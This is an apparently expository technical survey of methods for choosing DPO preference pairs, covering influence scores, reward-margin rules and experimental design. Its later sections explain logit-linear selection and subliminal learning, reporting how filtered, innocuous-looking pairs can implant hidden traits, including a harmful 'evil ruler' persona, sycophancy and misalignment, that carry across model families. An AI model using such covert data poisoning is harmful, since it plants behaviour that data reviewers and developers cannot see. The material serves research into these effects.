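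Fein and Aranguiz-Dias fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. With only 1.2 million adapter parameters, they could work with the Hessian $H$ more directly. For each of 100 validation pairs, they used conjugate gradient, a standard iterative method, to solve $(H + \lambda I)x = g$ without inverting the Hessian, where $g$ is the validation pair's gradient. The dot product of $x$ with a training pair's gradient then gave the training pair's influence. They averaged this over the validation pairs, removed the training pairs that appeared most harmful, and retrained from the original model.

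Removing the worst 10% of the training data improved accuracy by 1.5% over training on all of it, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error is around three percentage points. To save compute, the researchers had also left out the posts being summarised, so the model judged each summary without its source post. The result is weak evidence that influence-based pruning helps a reward model.

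The comparison with plain gradient similarity produced larger effects. Gradient similarity was about as good as chance at finding harmful pairs but better than the influence function at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs it rated most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the influence function's top 30% left it at about 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that harmful pairs lie where the loss curves steeply, so finding them requires the Hessian, while helpful pairs lie in flatter regions where the Hessian changes little. If that holds beyond this one small dataset, the simpler score would be better for choosing which examples to keep, and the Hessian would be worth computing mainly for choosing which to discard.

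## Which preference pairs can still teach the model something?

Influence scores need a gradient for every preference pair, so many selection rules for preference data use reward margins instead. Some researchers keep the pairs with the largest margins, because those labels are the most likely to be right, while others keep the pairs with the smallest, because the model has the most left to learn from them.

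### How the margin sets the size of an update

Write $m$ for a pair's implicit margin, so that its DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, which equals $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model stays fixed, so only the trained model's log probabilities change with the parameters, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g^+ - g^-),$$

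where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. If the gradients are the same size, a pair with a margin of 4 therefore produces an update about 1/28 as large as a pair with a margin of 0. At a margin of −4, where the model strongly prefers the rejected response, the weight is 0.98.

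Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, put this gradient into the first-order influence score, which becomes

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\; v \cdot (g^+ - g^-).$$

Here $v$ is the direction that lowers the DPO loss on a set of validation pairs, so a positive score predicts that training on the pair will lower that loss. The implicit margin sets the weight at the front, but the sign of the dot product determines whether the pair helps or harms. The model may therefore have little left to learn from a pair with a wide margin, but a narrow margin doesn't mean that training on the pair will help.

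The margin also depends on $\beta$. If the log-ratio for the chosen response exceeds the one for the rejected response by 40, the margin is 4 at $\beta = 0.1$ but only 0.4 at $\beta = 0.01$, where the weight is still 0.40. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) set $\beta$ to 0.01 and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 3,000 selected pairs. The model did about as well as one trained on the full dataset, which was 20 times larger. They attribute this to the smaller $\beta$, which lets pairs with wide margins keep producing useful gradients.

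### Four rules applied to two pairs

Suppose a developer can include only one of two pairs. The reward model gives pair A an explicit margin of 4 and pair B an explicit margin of 3. The language model's implicit margins are 3.5 for A and 0.5 for B.

A rule that keeps the pairs with the largest explicit margins selects A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge would agree with the label 98% of the time for A and 95% of the time for B.

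In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) keep the pairs with the smallest implicit margins, which selects B. B's weight in the DPO gradient is 0.38, about 13 times A's weight of 0.029. They also argue from information theory that the model is most uncertain about a pair with a margin of 0, so it gains the most information from that pair's label.

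Deng and colleagues combine the two margins and keep the pairs for which both are large. Their reason is label noise. If chance determined every label, the best a model could do would be to give each response a 50% chance of winning, which it can achieve by setting all the parameters of its reward to zero. Milder noise shrinks the parameters part of the way. A large margin makes it less likely that noise has reversed the label, so selecting on it counteracts the shrinkage. The method, BeeS, converts each margin to a probability $p$ by cutting it off at a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$ and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1. It then combines the explicit and implicit probabilities as if they were independent pieces of evidence:

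$$P = \frac{p_{\text{ex}}\,p_{\text{im}}}{p_{\text{ex}}\,p_{\text{im}} + (1-p_{\text{ex}})(1-p_{\text{im}})}.$$

With limits of −5 and 5, pair A has probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85, which combine to 0.98. Pair B has 0.80 and 0.55, which combine to 0.83. (BeeS leaves $\beta$ out of its implicit margin, so this example assumes $\beta = 1$.)

Huang and colleagues start from a property of DPO's ideal solution, in which the implicit margin of every pair equals its explicit margin. The distance still to go is therefore a measure of what the model can learn. They call their version alignment potential:

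$$M_{AP} = |r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)| - |\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)|.$$

Pair A scores 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 and pair B scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

| Rule | Pair A | Pair B | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest explicit margin | 4 | 3 | A |
| Smallest implicit margin | 3.5 | 0.5 | B |
| Largest combined margin | 0.98 | 0.83 | A |
| Largest alignment potential | 0.5 | 2.5 | B |

Alignment potential subtracts quantities with different units, so its ranking depends on $\beta$. If $\beta$ were a fifth as large, the implicit margins would be 0.7 and 0.1, and A would score higher, at 3.3 to 2.9. Huang and colleagues note that the method approaches ranking by largest explicit margin as $\beta$ shrinks and by smallest implicit margin as $\beta$ grows. They list the need to tune $\beta$ as a limitation.

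The papers also measure different implicit margins, because a model that has not started DPO has none. Qi and colleagues compare an existing preference-trained Llama 3 model with the version from before that training. Deng and colleagues train a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 random pairs from the pool and compare it with its starting point. Huang and colleagues use the SimPO margin, which before training shows only which response the model gives a higher probability per token, not what it has learned about preferences.

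### Pairs that the model ranks the wrong way

The rules differ most on pairs for which the model prefers the rejected response. Pair C, for example, has an explicit margin of 3 and an implicit margin of −3. If the label is right, the model has more to learn from C than from A or B, and DPO gives C a weight of 0.95. Yet its alignment potential is |3| − |−3| = 0, the same as if the model already ranked the pair correctly by 3. Without the absolute values, C would score 3 − (−3) = 6.

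Huang and colleagues first derived the version without absolute values, then added them to guard against errors by the reward model. Their mislabelled example scores 11.7 without absolute values but only 0.7 with them, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. They also used each version to select the top 10% of a dataset and had GPT-4 judge the selected pairs again. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's labels notably more often on the pairs selected using absolute values.

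The safeguard can also give low scores to correctly labelled pairs, because the formula doesn't separate labelling errors from model errors. If a model strongly prefers flattering answers and the dataset correctly marks them as rejected, alignment potential would give those pairs low scores, even though a developer trying to reduce flattery would most want to keep them.

Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed implicit margin, which puts pair C ahead of A and B. Their theoretical argument does not cover this case. The weight in the DPO gradient is highest at a margin of 0 only if negative margins are excluded; otherwise it keeps rising towards 1 as the margin falls. Qi and colleagues call negative margins undesirable and assume well-aligned data, but their rule does not remove pairs with negative margins. If the scoring model disagrees with the label on more than a tenth of the pool, selecting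 10% of the pool will pick only pairs where they disagree.

BeeS gives pair C a combined probability of 0.5, the lowest of the three. Deng and colleagues advise setting the threshold to exclude negative margins.

### The case for hard pairs

Qi and colleagues tested their rule on four preference datasets of 61,000 to 385,000 pairs, keeping 10% of each. They then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the selected pairs. Its length-adjusted win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 was 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than with a random 10%. It matched or beat the win rate from training on the full dataset, and in the closest case the two differed by 0.03 points.

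They also used the selected pairs to train 2-billion-parameter reward models. Overall accuracy was 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points higher than with random selection, but on three of the four datasets this gain hid a drop in accuracy on reasoning questions. The largest drop was on RLHFlow, from 75.6% to 69.9%.

Huang and colleagues kept the top 40% of a dataset, about 24,000 pairs, and trained with SimPO. Selecting pairs by alignment potential rather than at random raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 2.5 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 6.2 points for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Selecting by a large explicit margin or a small implicit margin also helped, but by less.

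A theorem supports the metric by showing that always training on the pair with the largest gap between current and ideal margins takes less than half as many steps as training on random pairs. The theorem uses the true reward rather than a reward model's estimate, and its version of the gap omits the safeguard against wrong labels. It therefore explains why large gaps speed up learning when the labels are reliable, but a developer with a noisy dataset cannot assume that they are.

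### The case against pairs that are too hard

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a closely related score. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half with DPO and measured its loss on the other half. They did this for three random splits, which gave six models and three loss measurements for every pair. Since the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, a high loss means a low or negative margin.

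Difficulty measured this way is a stable property of a pair. Gao and colleagues also recorded the training step after which a model reliably favoured the chosen response, for 300 test pairs in 40 runs across four models. The models learned the pairs in a similar order from run to run, and the rank correlation between this order and the validation loss was at least 0.92 for each model.

Adding the hardest pairs to the training data lowered the win rate by 9.4% across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Shuffling the easy pairs gave similar results to training on the easiest first, so the benefit came from excluding the hardest pairs rather than from the order of training.

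Training on only the easiest half of the UltraFeedback dataset raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 15.1% with ordinary DPO to 27.1%, and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%. These gains probably overstate the effect of selection. Gao and colleagues took the DPO results from an earlier paper instead of running DPO themselves, and the comparison did not include a model trained on a random half of the data. They also chose the 50% threshold after seeing results on the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts, though with a different judge.

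One explanation for the harm is that the hard pairs have wrong labels. To test this, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, which did not help. This rules out most of those labels being wrong, but many could still have been. If 30% of the hard pairs had wrong labels, reversing every label would leave 70% wrong. Gao and colleagues also tried reversing only the labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores, and win rates rose by less than one point.

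Gao and colleagues' explanation is that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen models of three sizes on varying shares of the data, starting from the easiest pairs. The best share rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the peak of a curve fitted to ten runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increase with model size fits the explanation.

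*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the harm to the DPO loss. The loss depends only on the difference between the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's log probability falls more. This is called likelihood displacement and is common when the two responses are similar. SFT on the chosen response avoids the problem because it raises that response's probability directly.

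Pang and colleagues defined difficulty by an explicit margin, the difference between the dataset's quality ratings for the two responses in a pair. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 easy, medium or hard pairs from UltraFeedback, and results worsened as the margin shrank. They then used SFT for about the hardest tenth of the pairs and DPO for the others. This gave a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO on all the pairs, but the model did worse than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. When they used SFT for about half of the pairs, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 3.8%, about the same as before preference training.

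They also tested Gao and colleagues' method on an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, where its win rate was 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary DPO. Authors may not tune a rival method as carefully as their own, but a gap this large is a reason to test the method again before relying on it.

### Why the results conflict

Deng and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They used several rules to select sets of 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each set with DPO. The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to a reference response.

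| Pairs used for training | Summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Most positive implicit margin | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margin | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Most positive explicit margin | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Largest combined margin | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
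| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Pairs with implicit margins near zero did worse than random pairs on all three datasets, and pairs with the most negative margins did far worse. The training loss fell as quickly on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, so the model learned from them easily, but it learned the wrong preferences. These results count strongly against a rule that ranks pairs from the lowest signed margin upwards. However, Qi and colleagues found that their version of that rule beat random selection on UltraFeedback. The two groups used different scoring models, budgets and target models, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

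Label quality explains some of the disagreement. A small or negative implicit margin can mean either that the model has something to learn or that the label is doubtful. Huang and colleagues used responses that the target models had written and a reward model had labelled. Choosing pairs with small implicit margins helped there, perhaps because the pairs already had fairly clear explicit margins. In datasets with noisier labels, the same rule may mostly select mislabelled pairs.

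Neither margin was reliable alone in the comparison by Deng and colleagues. Selecting pairs with a large implicit margin did worse than random selection on summaries, and selecting those with a large explicit margin did slightly worse than random on dialogue. Combining the margins beat random selection on all three tasks. However, the reward model added little when they trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The combination scored 19.5%, compared with 19.3% for the implicit margin alone and 12.3% for random selection.

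### How much the two responses differ

Margins measure how much better one response is, but not how many other differences the model could learn from the pair. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, divide the explicit margin by a measure of the total difference:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r^+ - r^-) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}.$$

In this formula, $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the rewards of the two responses, $e$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between their log probabilities under the starting model. Suppose pair A has $e = 400$ and $p = 99$, while pair B has $e = 150$ and $p = 49$. A scores 0.0010 and B scores 0.0023, even though A has the larger explicit margin.

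Huang and Goyal compared two versions of a dataset built from the same 60,000 prompts. Each pair contained one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from the weaker Mistral-7B, and the versions differed only in which response was labelled the winner. When a reward model chose the winner, training on the pairs raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate from 14.2% to 20.0%. When Gemma's response always won, the win rate fell to 10.3%. Always choosing Gemma also rewards whatever distinguishes its style, such as a greater use of emojis.

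Across many such datasets, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement from training, compared with 0.43 for the explicit margin alone. That correlation compares whole datasets, so it does not show that DCRM can rank individual pairs. In a more direct test, Huang and Goyal re-paired the existing responses to each prompt, choosing the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the one with the largest explicit margin. The new pairs had slightly smaller margins, but the responses within them were much more alike, and the models trained on them did better.

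### Why the most influential pairs can mislead

Zhang and colleagues used influence to test which pairs help. They drew 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, on the training pairs with DPO for five epochs. After each epoch, they computed every training pair's influence on the validation loss and divided the pairs by influence into three equal groups. They continued training from that checkpoint on each group separately and tracked the loss and average implicit margin on the test pairs.

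Training on the third of pairs with the lowest influence scores made the model worse. Training loss fell, but test loss rose and the average test margin dropped below zero, so the model came to favour the rejected responses on average. Because the score is signed, this third includes pairs scored as harmful to validation performance as well as pairs with little effect.

The middle group did best, with a steady fall in test loss and a steady rise in the test margin.

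With the most influential group, the test loss fell at first and then rose, while the average test margin kept growing. A larger margin means a lower loss for any single pair, but the average margin and average loss can rise together if a few pairs gain a lot of margin while the others lose some. For example, two test pairs might each start with a margin of 1, for an average loss of 0.31. If training moves one margin to 6 and the other to −2, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss rises to 1.06, because the first pair's loss could fall by at most 0.31 while the second pair's rose to 2.13.

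Zhang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. Annotators disagree about what makes a good response, so the validation gradient is only a rough guide to what people prefer, and the pairs that match it most closely also match its errors. The initial fall in test loss suggests another possible cause. Influence is a local estimate, so a score computed at a checkpoint may become inaccurate once the model has trained on the pairs selected with it.

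The proposed remedy, the truncated influence function, keeps a pair only if its influence lies between a lower and an upper limit. Computing the influences for the Llama model took about ten hours on one H100 GPU, even with only 5,000 training pairs. This slowness motivated two substitutes that need no gradients. One is the implicit margin. The other, the loss difference, is a pair's DPO loss under the current model minus its loss under a copy trained on the validation pairs. A positive difference means that training on the validation pairs also improved the model's ranking of this pair.

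Both substitutes correlated strongly with influence, at 0.77 for the loss difference on the Qwen model and 0.67 for the implicit margin on the Llama model. The second correlation is surprising because it is positive, even though the weight $\sigma(-m)$ falls as the margin rises. The dot product explains this, because the gradients of correctly ranked pairs tend to point in the same direction as those of the validation pairs, while incorrectly ranked pairs tend to have opposing gradients and large weights. On this evidence, the pairs with the lowest signed margins are mostly harmful.

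The combined rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps a pair only if both substitutes fall in the middle of their ranges. Computing the scores for the Llama model took five minutes instead of ten hours. For each model, the pairs selected by the combined rule and by exact influence overlapped by about 77% after one epoch.

In their main tests, Zhang and colleagues held back 20% of UltraFeedback for validation and selected pairs from the rest. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the selected 64% of pairs gave it an 87.1% win rate over its SFT version on AlpacaEval, compared with 75.9% for a random 64% and 78.4% for the full training set. Selecting by alignment potential gave 80.9% for the same model, but the two methods were about equal for Qwen3-8B, at 71.5% and 71.1%.

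The rule still often beat full-data training after the researchers reversed up to 40% of the validation labels. They interpret this as robustness, but it may also mean that much of the benefit comes from removing extreme pairs, whatever the validation set contains. The percentile limits were also tuned, and the published tuning curves use the same four benchmarks as the main comparison, so the size of the gain needs to be tested on other benchmarks.

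A gradient-free substitute is also useful for ties, pairs in which the annotator preferred neither response. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) compares choosing ties by influence with choosing them by the absolute implicit margin. A large margin on a tie means that the model scores one response much higher than the other, possibly because of a spurious feature such as style. The margin requires only forward passes, and the paper proves that it is the best choice on average if certain quantities follow a normal distribution.

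### Why one pair can help one model and harm another

Both parts of the influence formula, the weight and the dot product, depend on the model. The same pair might have a margin of 0 in one model and 4 in another, so its weight would be 0.5 in the first and 0.018 in the second. The weight changes the size of the effect but not its sign, so a pair can help one model and harm another only if the dot product has a different sign in each.

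The same preference pair can teach different models different things when its responses differ in several ways. Suppose the chosen response is both more accurate and more formal. A model that can already recognise the error in the rejected response may learn mainly about accuracy. A weaker model may only be able to learn to prefer formal answers, which would hurt its performance if the validation pairs favour a casual tone.

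Zhang and colleagues found that their rule selected different pairs for different models. The selections overlapped more within the Pythia family than between families. Selecting by GPT-4's ratings, which are the same for every model, helped Llama-3.1-8B on all four benchmarks, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's win rate on one of them, Vicuna-Bench, from 62.1% with the full data to 52.2%. Vicuna-Bench has few prompts, so this ten-point drop is weaker evidence than it looks.

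Other results suggest that models agree on more than this. Deng and colleagues found that the implicit margins of a 1-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family were strongly correlated. The 10% of the data they selected with the smaller models also improved Mistral and Qwen models. Qi and colleagues argue that a separate scoring model can find good pairs for any target model. Gao and colleagues found that difficulty scores from a 3-billion-parameter model also helped to train a 7-billion-parameter one, though slightly less than the larger model's own scores.

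These findings are compatible if mostly the same pairs are harder for different models, but some models can handle harder pairs than others. A developer could then reuse a smaller model's difficulty ranking, but would have to choose a new cut-off for each model.

### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

All of these rules apply to data that already has labels. Human labels often cost far more than the responses, so it can make sense to generate many responses and choose which pairs to send to annotators. For example, sixteen responses to one prompt form 120 possible pairs.

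Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, treat the choice of pairs as an experimental design problem. They choose how often to sample each possible pair, collect the labels and train with DPO. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one, and show that the choice of pairs affects both bounds through a single information matrix, which describes how precisely the labels determine the parameters that matter for the final model.

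Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in one label is proportional to $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, where $m$ is the true margin. This is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.018 at a margin of 4, so labels on close pairs are more informative, other things being equal. The argument for choosing close pairs is stronger before labelling than after, because none of them has been mislabelled yet. It still assumes that annotators' mistakes are random in the way the model describes. If annotators consistently misjudge close pairs, for instance by preferring the longer response, the trained model will learn that bias from the extra labels.

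Selecting pairs with the matrix also favours variety, because a hundred labels that all give information about the same parameter leave the others uncertain. In DPO experiments on film reviews and on helpful and harmless dialogue, Han and colleagues' designs matched the performance of other selection methods with fewer labels.

Their method chooses all the pairs in advance, which suits companies that send annotation work out in batches. Adaptive methods choose new pairs as the model learns. Han and colleagues describe one, by Lin and co-workers (2025), that selects pairs using a reward estimate derived from the current language model. This keeps the selection up to date, but annotators have to label pairs during training.

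Selection can start earlier, with the prompts. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) reports experiments in which a model wrote up to 16 responses to each prompt and each response received a reward-based score. The worst of 16 responses averaged 0.092 for high-quality prompts and 0.063 for low-quality ones. The best responses also scored higher for high-quality prompts, and generating more responses did not close the gap. A DPO pair can raise the probability of a good response only if the model has written one, so a poor prompt limits what any later choice of pairs can achieve.

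## Can log-probability shifts find the pairs that push a model toward a behaviour?

A reward margin can measure how clear the preference in a pair is, or how much of it the model still has to learn, but not which behaviour training on the pair would encourage. Logit-linear selection (LLS), the log-probability shift method from Aden-Ali and colleagues, ranks pairs by how strongly they are connected to a behaviour that the developer describes in a system prompt.

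### Scoring a pair

Write $s$ for the system prompt. The score of a pair is

$$w = \big[\log \pi(y^+ \mid x, s) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x, s)\big] - \big[\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big].$$

Suppose $s$ tells the model that it loves owls. In one invented pair, a parent asks how to get a toddler to sleep. The chosen response suggests dim lights and a quiet room, and the rejected one suggests a cartoon. Each is 24 tokens long, and the scoring model gives them these log probabilities:

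| | Chosen | Rejected | Preference for chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the system prompt | −42 | −40 | −2 |
| With the system prompt | −45 | −49 | +4 |

The score is 4 − (−2) = 6. The system prompt lowers the log-probability of the rejected response by 9 and that of the chosen response by only 3. If the labels were swapped, the score would be −6.

According to Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of reading-group slides, LLS then divides each score by the length of the response, discards the negative scores and keeps a top fraction of the rest. Dividing by length matters because a log probability is a sum over tokens, so long responses tend to have larger shifts. The bedtime pair scores 6/24 = 0.25 per token. A pair with 90-token responses and a raw score of 9 would rank above it before the division but below it afterwards, at 9/90 = 0.10.

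Each pair requires four log probabilities and no gradients. A pool of 740,000 pairs therefore needs about three million forward passes.

The raw score is also an implicit reward margin with $\beta = 1$, where the model with the system prompt replaces the trained model and the same model without the prompt is the reference. Using a prompt in place of training avoids the problem that every implicit margin is zero before DPO begins.

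### Log probabilities as an inner product

It isn't obvious that a pair about bedtime could teach a model anything about owls. Aden-Ali and colleagues explain it with an approximation:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x, s) \approx \phi(s) \cdot \psi(x, y).$$

The vector $\phi(s)$ depends only on the system prompt, and the vector $\psi(x,y)$ depends only on the user's prompt and the response. The log probabilities form a table with a row for every system prompt and a column for every combination of user prompt and response. The approximation holds if this table has low rank, meaning that a short list of numbers (about 10,000) for each row and each column is enough to reproduce it.

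*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) summarises the evidence, most of it from earlier work by Golowich, Liu and Shetty. They computed samples of such a table for a range of language models and found that the error of a low-rank approximation falls as a power of the number of dimensions. The pattern persisted when they made the samples up to 16 times larger. It was absent in untrained models and appeared early in pretraining. They could also write a coherent continuation of one text by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical texts. According to Stanford's slides, a transformer, the standard design for language models, does not have to behave like this. Researchers have observed low rank in trained models, but it could fail in a model that no one has measured.

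Under this approximation, the system prompt shifts the model's vector by $v = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, where $\phi(\varnothing)$ is the vector with no system prompt. Each preference pair has a difference vector $d = \psi(x,y^+) - \psi(x,y^-)$. Substituting the approximation into the score gives $w \approx v \cdot d$, so LLS picks the pairs whose difference vectors have the largest components along $v$.

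The next step needs an assumption about training. Aden-Ali and colleagues suppose that fine-tuning mostly moves the default vector and leaves the response vectors $\psi$ nearly where they were. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same weight in the gradient, so the first update moves the default vector along the sum of the difference vectors. The distance it moves towards $v$ is then proportional to

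$$v \cdot \sum_i d_i \approx \sum_i w_i.$$

The sum of the scores therefore predicts how far training will push the model towards behaving as if it had the system prompt.

Shetty presents a theorem that extends this beyond the first step. If the approximation holds and the response vectors stay fixed, DPO on the selected pairs gives the student (the model trained on them) implicit margins that correlate with those the system prompt would have produced. The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, so a developer can't use it to predict whether the change will be noticeable. It also assumes that the scoring model is nearly the same as the model DPO starts from.

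Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a love of owls from another model's lists of numbers, fits the same account. If a model samples a response $y$ while it has the system prompt, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x, s) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big) \geq 0.$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is never negative. Text that the model writes under a system prompt therefore has, on average, a log-probability at least as high with that prompt as without it, whatever the text is about. LLS searches existing text for the same shift.

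### How weak correlations add up

Two random directions in a 10,000-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, with a typical correlation of about 0.01, positive or negative. Most preference pairs therefore push the model very slightly towards or away from any given behaviour.

Suppose that a pair's true push on the student, in arbitrary units, has a standard deviation of 1. Across the whole pool the pushes average zero, but selection raises the average to 0.02. Nobody could see this in a single pair, since about 49% of the selected pairs still push the wrong way. But the average push adds up in proportion to the number of pairs $n$, while random variation adds up only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$:

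| Pairs | Signal ($0.02\,n$) | Noise ($\sqrt{n}$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 |
| 25,000 | 500 | 158 |

With 25,000 pairs, the total would fall below zero less than one time in a thousand. A random subset of the same size would have the same noise but no signal.

Repeating a small dataset does not have this benefit. Ten passes over the same 2,500 pairs multiply both the signal and the noise by ten, to 500 each. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They found that subliminal learning from number sequences was stronger with more unique sequences, and that extra passes over a small set were no substitute.

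The calculation also assumes that the pairs' errors are independent. If the errors of every two pairs had a correlation of just 0.001, the noise for 25,000 pairs would rise from 158 to about 806, which is more than the signal. Such a correlation could arise because many pairs in a preference dataset share a source, format or author, and the scoring model could misjudge all of them in the same way.

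### Experiments on ordinary preference data

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the method on Tulu 2.5, a general preference dataset for training helpful assistants. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored the pairs, and they kept the top tenth. They then removed examples directly related to the target behaviour, trained students on the rest and tested them without the system prompt. Shetty describes three kinds of behaviour:

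| Behaviour | System prompt | Filter | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal preference | Loves an animal and brings it up in everything it writes | No example mentions the animal | Share of answers that mention the animal |
| Response language | Answers only in a given language | English examples only | Share of answers in that language |
| Harmful persona | An evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity | Examples directly related to the prompt | Number of answers that an AI judge calls misaligned |

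For animals and languages, the test used ten general-knowledge prompts, with 100 answers to each. All three behaviours appeared in the trained models. One student model's explanation of personal budgeting included a warning about "the elephant in the bushes", meaning large unexpected bills. A model trained only on English text answered in another language.

The language experiment has the most convincing filter, because it is easy to check that a dataset contains no Spanish, whereas removing every example with the word "owl" would still leave examples about feathers, forests and the night. Filtering has already left such clues in a related method, in which a model with a hidden preference answers ordinary instructions and a filter removes any answer that refers to the preference. Feng and colleagues report that later researchers found people and AI judges could often identify the preference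 by reading the filtered data.

The persona result is harder to interpret. One of the test questions tells the model it rules a kingdom and asks how it would handle challenges to its authority. A student that answers like a tyrant may have learned a general disposition to harm people, or it may have become more willing to play the role it was given.

A random baseline is needed even when a study uses a filter or reports a striking answer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, by Hu, Koyejo and Potts, includes one in a separate replication. They used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to select 25,000 of 740,000 Tulu 2.5 pairs for sycophancy, and another 25,000 for misalignment. For both traits, the selected pairs had more effect than random ones.

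### Transfer between model families

In the original experiments, pairs selected by the OLMo model also changed other students' animal preferences and made them more misaligned. Hu and colleagues found that the effects also carried over when they trained five students, four of them unrelated to the small scoring model, including Llama, Qwen and a newer OLMo model.

This would let a developer score a pool with a small model and train a large one. The theory also predicts it if different models have similar response vectors. But the theorem doesn't cover this case, and subliminal learning with numbers is evidence against the prediction. Anthropic found that number sequences from one model did not reliably pass on an animal preference to a student with a different base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because they came from the same checkpoint. Anthropic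 concluded that the sequences contained model-specific patterns.

Both results could be true if different models share vectors for ordinary prose but not for arbitrary lists of numbers. This is plausible because models from different companies train on much of the same prose, but it would mean that the assumption of shared vectors holds only for some kinds of data. A developer who wants to use another model's scores to select code or tables would have to test whether the assumption holds for those too.

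### The same pairs under different training settings

The LLS score depends on the scoring model, the system prompt and the pair, but not on the student's training settings, which can determine whether the behaviour appears at all.

In preliminary experiments earlier in 2026, Feng and collaborators kept the 5% of pairs that scored highest for an owl preference and used them to train a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student with DPO. Students trained with a higher LoRA rank mentioned owls more often when telling a story. They saw the opposite with number sequences, where lower ranks did better. The trend disappeared when they asked the student to name its favourite animal in one word.

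The November paper by Feng and colleagues covers more datasets and target behaviours, and it revises that finding. Wherever LLS worked, models trained with low-rank adapters acquired the behaviour more strongly than fully fine-tuned models. The effect weakened as adapter rank increased in some cases and stayed roughly flat in others. The gap between adapters and full fine-tuning was much larger for subliminal learning. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving model, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, and a student with a rank-1 adapter did so 87% of the time.

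These figures are the strongest effects the researchers found at each rank after trying several learning rates and discarding those that made the student incoherent. This is a fair way to compare ranks, but a developer who trains once at an ordinary learning rate should expect a weaker effect.

On 15,000 pairs from SHP, a dataset of ranked Reddit answers, a larger value of the DPO parameter $\beta$ strengthened the effect for both adapters and full fine-tuning. With a small $\beta$, the behaviour did not appear. The theory does not easily explain this, because Shetty mostly reasons about the limit in which $\beta$ approaches zero, where DPO raises the chosen response's log probability relative to the rejected one's.

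One possible reason is that the linear approximation is accurate only near the starting model. A small $\beta$ lets the student move far from its reference, and the response vectors may not stay fixed over that distance. Feng and colleagues instead hypothesise that low ranks, large values of $\beta$ and more unique data all act as regularisation, which favours simple solutions, and that adopting one broad preference may be a simpler way to fit the data than learning thousands of unrelated details. They have only preliminary evidence for this.

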